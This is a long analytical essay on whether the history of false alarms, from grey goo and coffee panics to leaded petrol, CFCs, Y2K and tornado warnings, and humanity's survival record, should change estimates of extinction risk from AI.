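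The idea seemed less remote a few years later, when IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with individual xenon atoms. But in 2004, a review for the British government by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such self-copying machines were possible, and little interest among scientists in developing them. Drexler argued the same year that a factory working with atomic precision would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. The public lost interest, and those who still study the technology tend to worry more about the weapons it might make easy to produce. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) points out that manufacturing with atomic precision does not exist and may not be feasible.

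Grey goo is a poor example of a dangerous invention that turned out to be safe, because nobody invented it. It shows that a frightening calculation can be correct about doubling and still depend on a machine that nobody knows how to build. A sceptic can say the same of superintelligence. The comparison is weaker on effort, because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build far more capable AI, while the British review found hardly anyone trying to build replicators.

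Genetically modified food is a better example for the critics. Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the New York Times. Millions of people then ate the food for two decades, and in 2016 the American National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. Many people still opposed them, as one would expect from Orben's account. However, researchers had years of experience with an existing product to examine, and regulators could have withdrawn a crop that proved harmful, whereas those who expect an AI catastrophe doubt that anyone would get a second attempt.

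### What one mistaken fear can prove

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against what he calls the "coffeepocalypse" argument, which holds that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. He compares it to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander looks for a better argument behind the coffee example. The speaker may mean that most technologies turn out well, but the same people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The speaker may mean that the world has never ended, but nobody said coffee would end it. Or the example may be a reminder of many other moral panics that came to nothing. Alexander replies that the speaker would then have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers such as tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. He thinks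 nobody has made this comparison and that it may be impossible to make.

How the speaker found the example also matters. Suppose that 90% of past alarms were false under one theory and only 10% under another. An alarm picked at random is nine times as likely to be false under the first theory as under the second. But if someone searches through 100 alarms for a false one, the chance of finding at least one is practically 100% under the first theory and 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%, under the second. The coffee story is then almost no evidence for either theory. Alexander doubts that even a randomly chosen example would be strong evidence, since people know so much else about what is dangerous and what is safe.

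Alexander also criticizes his own side for doing the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, has told how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander used to like this story as a lesson in humility. He now thinks it refutes only people who are 100% certain that superintelligence is impossible, and few people are.

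Critics could answer that they never meant the coffee example to prove anything by itself. A person who has heard twenty stories of unfounded panics, and few of warnings that came true, may reasonably become harder to alarm, but only if the mix of stories people hear reflects how often each outcome occurs.

### Whether the worriers were wrong

Alexander adds in a footnote that the fear of coffee wasn't foolish. Monarchs worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help organize the Glorious and French Revolutions.

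Some defenders of past worriers generalize from cases like this one, arguing that the worriers often described the coming change correctly and that later generations laugh at them only because they no longer value what disappeared. Socrates complained that writing would make learners forgetful because they would stop using their memories, and few people now recite long poems from memory. An ancient critic might also feel vindicated to see that people sing together less for entertainment, children roam less on their own, and dancers have to consider that someone may film them.

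These cases are hand-picked too. Opponents can cite the parents who thought *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to Satanism, or the many dates set for the Rapture, and neither side has drawn a fair sample. A technology can also precede a change without causing it. And people who correctly predict a change may still be wrong that it will do harm, since most readers would not give up books to get better memories.

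Even if the defenders are right about every case, they have shown that people can foresee the loss of a custom. That would disprove the claim that worriers are always wrong, but it gives no reason to expect human extinction, which nearly everyone, not just an older generation, would consider a loss.

### How well AI fits the pattern

Some complaints about AI fit Orben's cycle closely. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors recall that in 2022 the press worried about copyright and about students cheating with ChatGPT. Extinction entered mainstream discussion only in spring 2023, after a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot and the open letters appeared. The history of radio and comics is a fair guide to the worries about copyright and cheating, and perhaps to some worries about children and chatbots.

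The history of technology panics is a worse guide to Hubinger's forecast. None of the fears in Orben's table involved mass death, and the people who voiced them mostly worried about other people's character, whereas Hubinger's forecast includes harm to himself. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They write that critics blamed Facebook for polarization and for harming children's mental health, but that nobody accused its founder of wiping out humanity, and that he gave no such warning himself. They call the reaction to AI unprecedented, which, if true, makes earlier panics weak precedents for it.

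The AI warnings are also unusual in that some come from within the industry. Preston and Wertham were doctors looking at other people's products, while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors, like Pitcher, see a commercial motive. That is plausible for a chief executive but less convincing for Coxon, who gave his warning as he was leaving, or for academics with no AI product to sell. Biologists also warned about their own field in the 1970s, when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which makes that case a closer parallel to AI than anything in the history of radio.

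Critics can also examine the AI warnings themselves instead of relying on old panics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and definitions of AI that assume it will become conscious. Papers like these deserve less trust, regardless of how earlier panics, such as the one over comic books, turned out. However, the reviewers searched for papers in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where they acknowledge much of the debate takes place.

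## Audits of past warnings, including those that proved right

Scott Alexander asked people who cite the fear of coffee to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had made the comparison. Several researchers have attempted parts of it, mostly for food, chemicals and medicines, by checking old alarms against later evidence. Those alarms have a much better record than the prophecies on lists of failed predictions.

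### What a fair count needs

A list of failed predictions covers only one of the four boxes in this table.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Leaded petrol | The swine flu epidemic expected in 1976 |
| **Nobody warned** | The first X-ray injuries, in 1896 | Zippers |

To work out the likelihood ratio of a warning, a researcher needs to know how many dangerous things and how many harmless things drew warnings, and how many of each did not. Without the counts of things that drew no warning, nobody can calculate what share of dangerous or harmless things drew one.

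The top right box also mixes false alarms with harms that people averted by acting on the warning. Only the false alarms count against the people who warned.

Counting cases as averted harms rather than false alarms can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a researcher studies 200 inventions. People warned about 60 of them, and 6 of those did harm. Nobody warned about the other 140, of which 4 did harm. If the 54 warnings not followed by harm were all false alarms, people warned about 60% of the dangerous inventions and 28% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. If the researcher changes only their view of what would have happened, and counts 18 of the 54 as averted harms, the figures become 86% and 21%, and the ratio rises to 4.1. The share of warnings that were right goes from 10% to 40%.

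The boxes are a simplification, since most substances are neither perfectly safe nor plainly deadly. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, make this point about carcinogens.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* began in 2001 as a collection of hazards that authorities had been slow to deal with. It dates the first credible warning about asbestos, for example, to 1898. The editors worried that they had collected only ignored warnings, so they invited industry representatives to send in cases of needless precaution, but no suitable examples emerged.

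In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms, most of them in a few books and reports by critics of regulation. They then compared each case with the latest scientific reviews.

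| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease. The 28 real risks include global warming and damage to the ozone layer.

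The low count of four false alarms out of 88 cases depends on a narrow definition. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so they counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The scare over the MMR vaccine fails the first condition because no authority restricted the vaccine. But large studies found no link with autism, and 10 of the original paper's 12 authors withdrew their support for its findings, so a measure of how often warnings are right should include it as a false alarm.

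Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged either real or false, 4 were false, or 12.5%. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 of 43, or 35%. If the undecided cases were false too, it would be 47 of 75, or 63%. Even then, the other 28 warnings were right, although critics had picked out all 75 as mistaken.

That last figure depends on which cases the audit labeled a "real risk". The count first appeared in a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In a response that year, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) called the audit an excellent idea but objected that it labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. He argued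 that a reviewer using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

Cox did not object to how the 88 cases were selected, but the selection matters too. Each is a warning that somebody thought mistaken, so the sample leaves out every warning that everyone accepts was right. It probably makes warnings in general look less reliable than they are.

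### A false alarm based on a base rate

Officials who warned of a swine flu epidemic used the kind of outside-view reasoning that critics now use against AI warnings. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain similar to the flu of 1918, and one died. As far as anyone knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 also suggested an eleven-year cycle, with another outbreak in 1977, although that pattern rested on three dates.

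President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never seriously discussed this. A British team gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine before officials stopped the program over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

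Hansen and Tickner still think vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision, given what scientists knew and how many people a repeat of the 1918 pandemic could have killed. That is a reasonable defense of Ford's decision, but the warning was still wrong.

### A sample chosen before the verdict

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University chose cases better by drawing on a catalog that Edward Lawless published in 1977. He used 31 of its public controversies about the health risks of technology, dating from 1948 to 1971. Lawless had selected them because people argued about them at the time, and later evidence changed the verdict on many. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

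In that sample, 58% of the warnings were right. Someone who knew only the lists of failed predictions would have guessed far fewer. The sample is small, though, and experts disagree on some of the verdicts. Hansen and Tickner report that Mazur called the alarm over the flavoring MSG false, but they list MSG as a real risk. The review in Resources calls the 1959 scare over traces of weedkiller in cranberries a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided.

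Mazur also found that valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they appeared on their own rather than amid news of other health threats. The amount of media coverage made no difference, and warnings that somebody had worked to publicize were right as often as the rest. If the same holds for AI, hype around a warning is a poor reason to dismiss it.

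The other signs are mixed for AI. Many of the people who warn about it are academics, but a forecast about systems that do not exist yet is hardly a routine research result. Mazur also counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, which is a much lower bar, since a chemical can harm some of its users without threatening civilization.

### Leaded petrol, the ozone layer and global warming

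In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Three years later five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning while making it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would also poison the public, so slowly that it would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed the harm. The US government held a conference in 1925, and the following year its expert committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for cars in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By then lead had impaired the intelligence of several generations of children. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* has a chapter on leaded petrol.

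Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. For more than forty years they seemed exceptionally safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would release their chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Molina and Rowland had the chemistry right but did not foresee the hole, so in that respect the damage was worse than they had warned.

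Ozone depletion is the best example of an averted harm because some of the damage had already appeared and scientists understood its cause. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global warming, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between expected and actual greenhouse gas emissions. James Hansen's 1988 projection had shown about 50% too much warming, largely because he expected more methane and CFCs than people emitted. CFC emissions were lower than he expected partly because of the Montreal Protocol. A critic who looked only at temperatures would have blamed Hansen's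 physics for an error about emissions.

These cases show that alarming forecasts by experts sometimes prove right, which few careful critics of AI warnings deny. Picking them as evidence is also no fairer than picking Ehrlich's failed famine forecasts. None of the three warnings was about human extinction. Lead, CFCs and carbon dioxide do their damage over decades, which gave people time to measure it and change course. Governments took about fifty years to act on Henderson's warning, which would be far too slow if AI catastrophe came as suddenly as some forecasters fear.

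### The dispute over Y2K

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks, power grids and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems. The feared failures did not happen, and many people decided that the threat had been a hoax.

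Programmers who had done the Y2K repairs replied that their work had prevented serious failures. They had found many real faults, and some of those they missed did cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome.

The best argument that Y2K was a false alarm comes from the countries that did much less to prepare. Italy and Russia started late and spent little, yet they also had few serious failures. Their experience shows roughly what happened to people who did not act on the warning, but the comparison is imperfect because some of those countries relied less on computers and could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. The most plausible reading is that the fault was real and the repairs prevented much disruption, but the predictions of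 general collapse were wrong. Y2K therefore counts as partly an averted harm and partly a false alarm.

If people spend heavily on AI safety and no catastrophe follows, they will have the same argument, but without a comparison case like Italy, because there is no second planet to look at. The lack of a comparison also makes it easy for someone whose prediction failed to claim credit for preventing the disaster. That claim needs evidence that people acted because of the warning and that their action removed the danger. Ehrlich, for instance, could not claim credit for the harvests that refuted him, since plant breeders had developed the new wheat varieties before his book came out.

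### How Clarke and Eddy choose whom to believe

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, tried to find out how to recognize a good warning in advance. They call people who give such warnings Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek mythology whom nobody believed. Their cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, the rise of ISIS and the 2008 financial crisis. In each case, they looked for an expert who had predicted the disaster from good data and been dismissed.

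Clarke and Eddy then drew up a template for assessing warnings. According to Big Think, it covers the qualities of the person warning, the decision-makers' response, the nature of the predicted event and the warning's critics. They apply it to dangers that have not materialized, which include AI, bio-hacking and malware, according to the publisher's description of their book.

Clarke particularly values a willingness to be tested. According to MIT News, he says Cassandras show their data to other experts, ask them to prove it wrong, and find that nobody can. This test works well for a claim about the height of a levee, which an engineer can measure, but it is weak for a forecast of what superintelligent AI would do, since critics may be unable to disprove the forecast simply because they have nothing to measure.

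A larger problem is that Clarke and Eddy started from disasters. Their method can show what successful warners have in common, but not how many unsuccessful warners shared those traits. Ehrlich, whose warnings proved wrong, was also an expert with plenty of data whom other experts dismissed. Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), thinks Clarke and Eddy have above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate, but is not convinced that they explained how they do it.

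Clarke describes a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people ignore warnings of a danger because it has never happened before. Critics make this mistake if they give AI catastrophe a probability of zero because no AI has yet caused one, but not if they start from a low, nonzero base rate.

### When a mostly false alarm is worth heeding

The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to *From Vision to Value*, a presentation by its director, Graham (2026). Most tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. The service's target is to keep the share of each year's warnings that are false alarms, called the false-alarm ratio, at 71% or less. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that it met this target in 9 of the 12 years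 they examined after 2010. If the ratio was 70% in 2025, about 2,100 of that year's warnings were false alarms and about 900 were followed by a tornado.

People who go to the basement when they hear a tornado warning are still behaving sensibly. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area and a 1% chance that it then hits a particular house, so the family there faces a 0.3% risk. Sheltering for twenty minutes is worthwhile if being caught upstairs would be worse than losing 333 times as long, or about four and a half days. Most people would give up far more time than that to avoid a serious injury.

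In 1978, the economist Talbot Page set out the general rule for deciding whether to act on a warning. As the National Academies summarize it, a decision-maker needs to know how bad a false alarm would be, how bad a missed danger would be, and how likely each is. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, a reasonable doubt about safety may be enough to justify acting.

False alarms also do harm that builds up over time, because people may ignore the next warning. RMS (2017), a company that models disaster risk, gives a hypothetical example. A town has a 10% chance, over the next twenty years, of a storm surge that would put 5,000 people in grave danger. If a recent false alarm leads 1% of them to ignore the evacuation order, that false alarm can be expected to cause five deaths.

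But forecasters who try to avoid false alarms miss more tornadoes. After a series of deadly storms in the spring of 2011, the Weather Service seems to have become more reluctant to issue warnings. The false-alarm ratio fell slightly, and more tornadoes struck without warning. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research that finds the pattern consistent with an effort to cut false alarms. In any field, experts who have never raised a false alarm may be warning too late.

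Supporters of AI warnings often use examples like the tornado warning, and these are good reasons to take precautions against an unlikely disaster. But if a tornado has a 30% chance of arriving, the ease of going downstairs doesn't raise that chance. Even a high probability doesn't justify every precaution, and someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance may still oppose a particular rule because they think it wouldn't work. Precautions against AI may also be far more burdensome than twenty minutes in a basement, for example if they delay a useful medicine. The swine flu program shows that even a well-meant precaution can hurt people.

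The Weather Service also issues thousands of warnings a year and soon learns which were right, which nobody can do with warnings of extinction.

### Whether builders give better warnings

Hubinger and Coxon both helped to build the technology they warn about, so it would be useful to know how often warnings from such people have been right. Neither audit shows this. Hansen and Tickner's table lists the subject of each alarm and who called it false, but not who raised it. In its account of Mazur's study, Resources mentions warnings from scientists, government officials and citizens' groups, but gives no separate figure for people working on the technology.

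One reason to take builders' warnings seriously is that builders usually have an interest in keeping quiet. The companies that sold leaded petrol and CFCs defended them against outside critics. Hansen and Tickner also cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that people with a stake in a technology tend to underestimate its risks. If builders rarely warn about harmless products, a warning from one of them is stronger evidence of danger. Suppose they would warn about half of deadly technologies and only 5% of harmless ones. A warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, enough to raise the estimated probability that a technology is deadly from 1% to about 9%.

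Those figures are invented, and in some industries insiders instead have an incentive to warn, as Pitcher suspects they do in AI. Many of the people who warned about Y2K were programmers and consultants whom companies then paid to fix it. Even sincere insiders may overrate the importance of their field.

Individual cases don't settle the question either. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s were warning about their own work. They later resumed under strict safety rules, and the epidemics they had feared never came. The warning may have been a false alarm, or the rules may have prevented a disaster, and there is no comparison case without the rules to show which.

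## Statistical limits on extinction risk from humanity's long survival

A count of past warnings can show how much a new warning should change an estimate of extinction risk, but not where the estimate should start. One possible starting point is humanity's survival so far. *Homo sapiens* has lived through ice ages, epidemics and huge volcanic eruptions for at least 200,000 years, which would be surprising if nature often killed off species like ours. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

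Humanity's record of survival covers every natural danger that people have faced, including those nobody has identified. Listing the natural dangers and adding up their risks could miss some, because nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

### How survival limits the rate

If the chance of extinction is the same small number μ every year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − μ)^t, which is almost exactly

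e^(−μt).

If the annual extinction rate μ were 1 in 10,000, a species would have about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years, compared with an 82% chance if μ were 1 in a million. Humanity's survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

To get an upper bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose a likelihood and solved for the rate. A species has a one-in-ten chance of lasting t years when e^(−μt) = 0.1, so

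μ = ln(10) / t = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115.

That is about 1 in 87,000 a year, or 0.12% a century. They also used a much stricter cutoff, at which a species would have only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting so long, and repeated the calculation for longer records.

| Length of record | Starting point | Yearly rate at one-in-ten likelihood | Yearly rate at one-in-a-million likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
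| 200,000 years | Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | An older fossil in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 588,000 years | Split from the Neanderthals | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 2 million years | First members of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The one-in-ten figure is a likelihood, not the probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000, which also depends on the prior. That probability is 10% for someone who began by treating every rate as equally plausible, and smaller for someone who already favored low rates.

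Grouping the same inventions differently changed the estimate tenfold. Humanity's survival record avoids this problem because counting it in years or centuries gives the same rate of extinction risk. The formula for a record without events, 0.5/(n + 1), gives 1 in 400,000 a year when n is 200,000 years, and 0.025% a century when n is 2,000 centuries.

The choice of starting date matters more. The bound from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* is ten times as strict as the first one, but *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals both died out during that time. The longer record therefore limits the risk that the whole genus dies out, and the risk to a single species could have been higher.

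The calculation also assumes a constant extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil studies in which this assumption fits many groups of species well. If the rate varied, the formula limits only its average over the whole period, so the rate could have been much higher for a short time.

### Whether lucky survivors would see the same record

Only a species that has developed science can date its own fossils. If developing science always takes a very long time, any species that does the calculation will find that it has a long history, however dangerous its past was. This observation selection effect could make the bound too low. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas disputes that survivors' records are biased in this way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the possibility and tested how much difference it would make, using four models of how long a species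 takes to become capable of such observations.

In the simplest model, the ability arrives in a single chance step, such as a mutation that makes language possible, and is equally likely to arrive in any year. Suppose the yearly chance of this step is one in a million and the yearly chance of extinction is one in a thousand. Only about one species in a thousand would take the step before dying out. Those that did would take it after about 1,000 years on average, because a species that needed much longer would almost certainly die out first. Scientists in the successful species would therefore typically find a history of about 1,000 years. Humanity's record is 200 times as long, so it is still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

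The correction therefore has a ceiling. However unlikely the step is, the likelihood of a rate μ never rises above

e^(−μt) × (1 + μt).

Replacing e^(−μt) with this expression raises the one-in-ten bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million bound from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

In the second model, the step becomes more likely as time passes, for example because a larger population produces more inventions. The third requires several steps in a row, such as tools, then language, then writing. Both allow more bias than the first, but a species in great danger would still have to complete the step or steps quickly. With two steps and the same rates as before, the survivors would have a history of about 2,000 years.

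These two models shift the bound a lot only if it is almost impossible for observers to appear early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to assume 16 successive steps to make a record of roughly 200,000 years typical at an annual extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. With that many steps, observers would have less than one chance in a trillion of appearing within the first 10,000 years.

In the fourth model, every species needs exactly the same time, τ, to become capable of science. Any species that makes the calculation has necessarily survived that long, so only the years after τ count as evidence, and the likelihood becomes

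e^(−μ(t − τ)).

If τ is 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of evidence remain, and the one-in-ten bound rises to about 1 in 2,200 a year. If τ is 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 for every rate, so the record provides no information about the rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time for developing science is implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the model requires humanity to have survived against odds of 485 million to one. (They print 200 million, but e^(−20) is about 1 in 485 million.) They ask why anyone who accepts that much luck in survival should rule out similar luck in developing science early.

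They also point out that people began to behave in recognizably modern ways at very different times in different regions. Such behavior was widespread in Europe and western Asia by about 45,000 years ago, but archaeologists have found artwork and advanced tools from 164,000 years ago in parts of Africa. This variation makes a rigid timetable less believable. The evidence is indirect, because people made art for tens of thousands of years before they were able to date fossils.

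### Checks against other species and natural disasters

The extinctions of other species provide a more independent test of the bound, because most of them did not affect whether humans would exist to study them. If the bound is sound, similar animals should not go extinct at much higher rates.

The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 556,000 a year per species. Other estimates from fossils are several times lower. All are well below 1 in 87,000 a year. The highest is slightly above the 1 in 870,000 bound from the genus *Homo*, but humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live in many habitats and can eat almost anything.

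*Homo erectus* survived for over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median survival time for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Our species' 200,000 years of survival is therefore unremarkable. However, some of these relatives probably died out because of competition from modern humans, despite having survived for so long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this an early form of anthropogenic risk.

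Natural disasters big enough to threaten the whole species also appear to be rare. The fossil record of the past 541 million years contains five major mass extinctions. Counting smaller ones brings the total to 18, or about one every 30 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometers across hit the Earth about once every six million years.

Volcanoes are harder to reconcile with the 1 in 87,000 bound, because one recent estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material at one every 17,000 years. If each of them wiped out humanity, the bound would be wrong, but evidence from Toba, an Indonesian volcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago, suggests that they do not. Some researchers have argued that Toba nearly killed off our ancestors, but people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse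 at the time. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, many other species should have disappeared. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) also judge a near-extinction unlikely, given newer evidence.

### Dangers that our ancestors did not face

Hubinger's forecast implies a risk of at least 1.05% a year, roughly 900 times the 1 in 87,000 bound. A species facing a 1.05% risk every year would have only a 50% chance of surviving 66 years. Humanity's long survival does not refute his forecast, because nobody in that history faced advanced AI.

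The survival formula makes the reason clear. Split the yearly risk into a natural part, n, and a part from AI, a, that applies only while the dangerous technology exists. The chance of humanity's record is then

e^(−n × 200,000) × e^(−a × years of exposure).

With no years of exposure to advanced AI, the second factor is 1 for any value of a. Humanity's survival record is equally likely whether advanced AI is harmless or certain to kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record should not change the estimate. Even with ten years of exposure at a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of survival would be about 90%.

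Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and they exclude nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change. They also warn against dismissing risks from future technology, such as artificial general intelligence. A critic of AI catastrophe arguments can still point to humanity's survival of its own inventions, but that record is far shorter and must be counted separately.

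Some dangers are partly natural and partly man-made. A disease that once would have died out in one valley can now spread by plane, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound still helps with these cases because it shows how much risk modern conditions would have to add for a higher estimate to be right. Someone who says that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern life has made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as the strictest reading of the 200,000-year record allows, or at least 870 times as dangerous as the 1 in 870,000 bound allows.

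Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that deep history offers little insight into the present risk of global catastrophe, even from natural hazards. He thinks several of these risks could be large, including those from pandemics and space weather. A solar storm that knocked out power grids might do enormous harm today, but people without electricity would hardly have noticed it. His objection is strongest for the collapse of civilization and weaker for extinction, because billions of people spread over every continent are harder to wipe out than a few bands of hunters.

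People can still use a low natural rate to judge where extinction risk comes from. If someone believes that the total risk of extinction this century is 1%, and nature contributes at most 0.12%, then at least 88% of that risk must come from human activity. But this conclusion depends on the assumed 1% total, because the natural bound doesn't limit the risk from human activity. Another person could accept the same bound, put the total at 0.05%, and not have to attribute any of it to human activity.

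Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to argue that the human contribution is larger. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest natural bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year.

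The comparison looks less decisive over a longer period. In *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, Alfano (2026) estimates the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange under high-alert conditions at 0.1% to 2%, though he emphasizes that his results depend mainly on his prior assumptions. If one exchange in a thousand caused extinction, the yearly extinction risk would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 50,000, close to his range for natural catastrophes of 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The claim that nuclear extinction is much likelier than natural extinction therefore depends heavily on how deadly a nuclear war would be.

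ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think technologies nobody has developed yet are plausibly the greatest direct threat of extinction. That is a judgment about where science is heading, and they do not derive it from humanity's record of survival.

### How often disasters kill a large share of humanity

History also contains disasters that more closely resemble AI catastrophes short of extinction. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters with estimates of world population, and found 17 such events, 11 of them after 1500.

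| Event | Years | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| **Wars** | | |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 1.1% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 3.1% |
| **Epidemics** | | |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 1.3% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic in Mexico | 1545–1548 | 1.7% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 2.2% |
| **Famines** | | |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 1.4% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 1.2% |
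| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and North Africa | 1876–1879 | 1.2% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 1.3% |

Eleven events in a little over five centuries is a rate of about 2% a year. In the published version, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt estimates that disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity occur at a tenth of that rate, or 0.2% a year, which implies about a 5% chance of one in 25 years.

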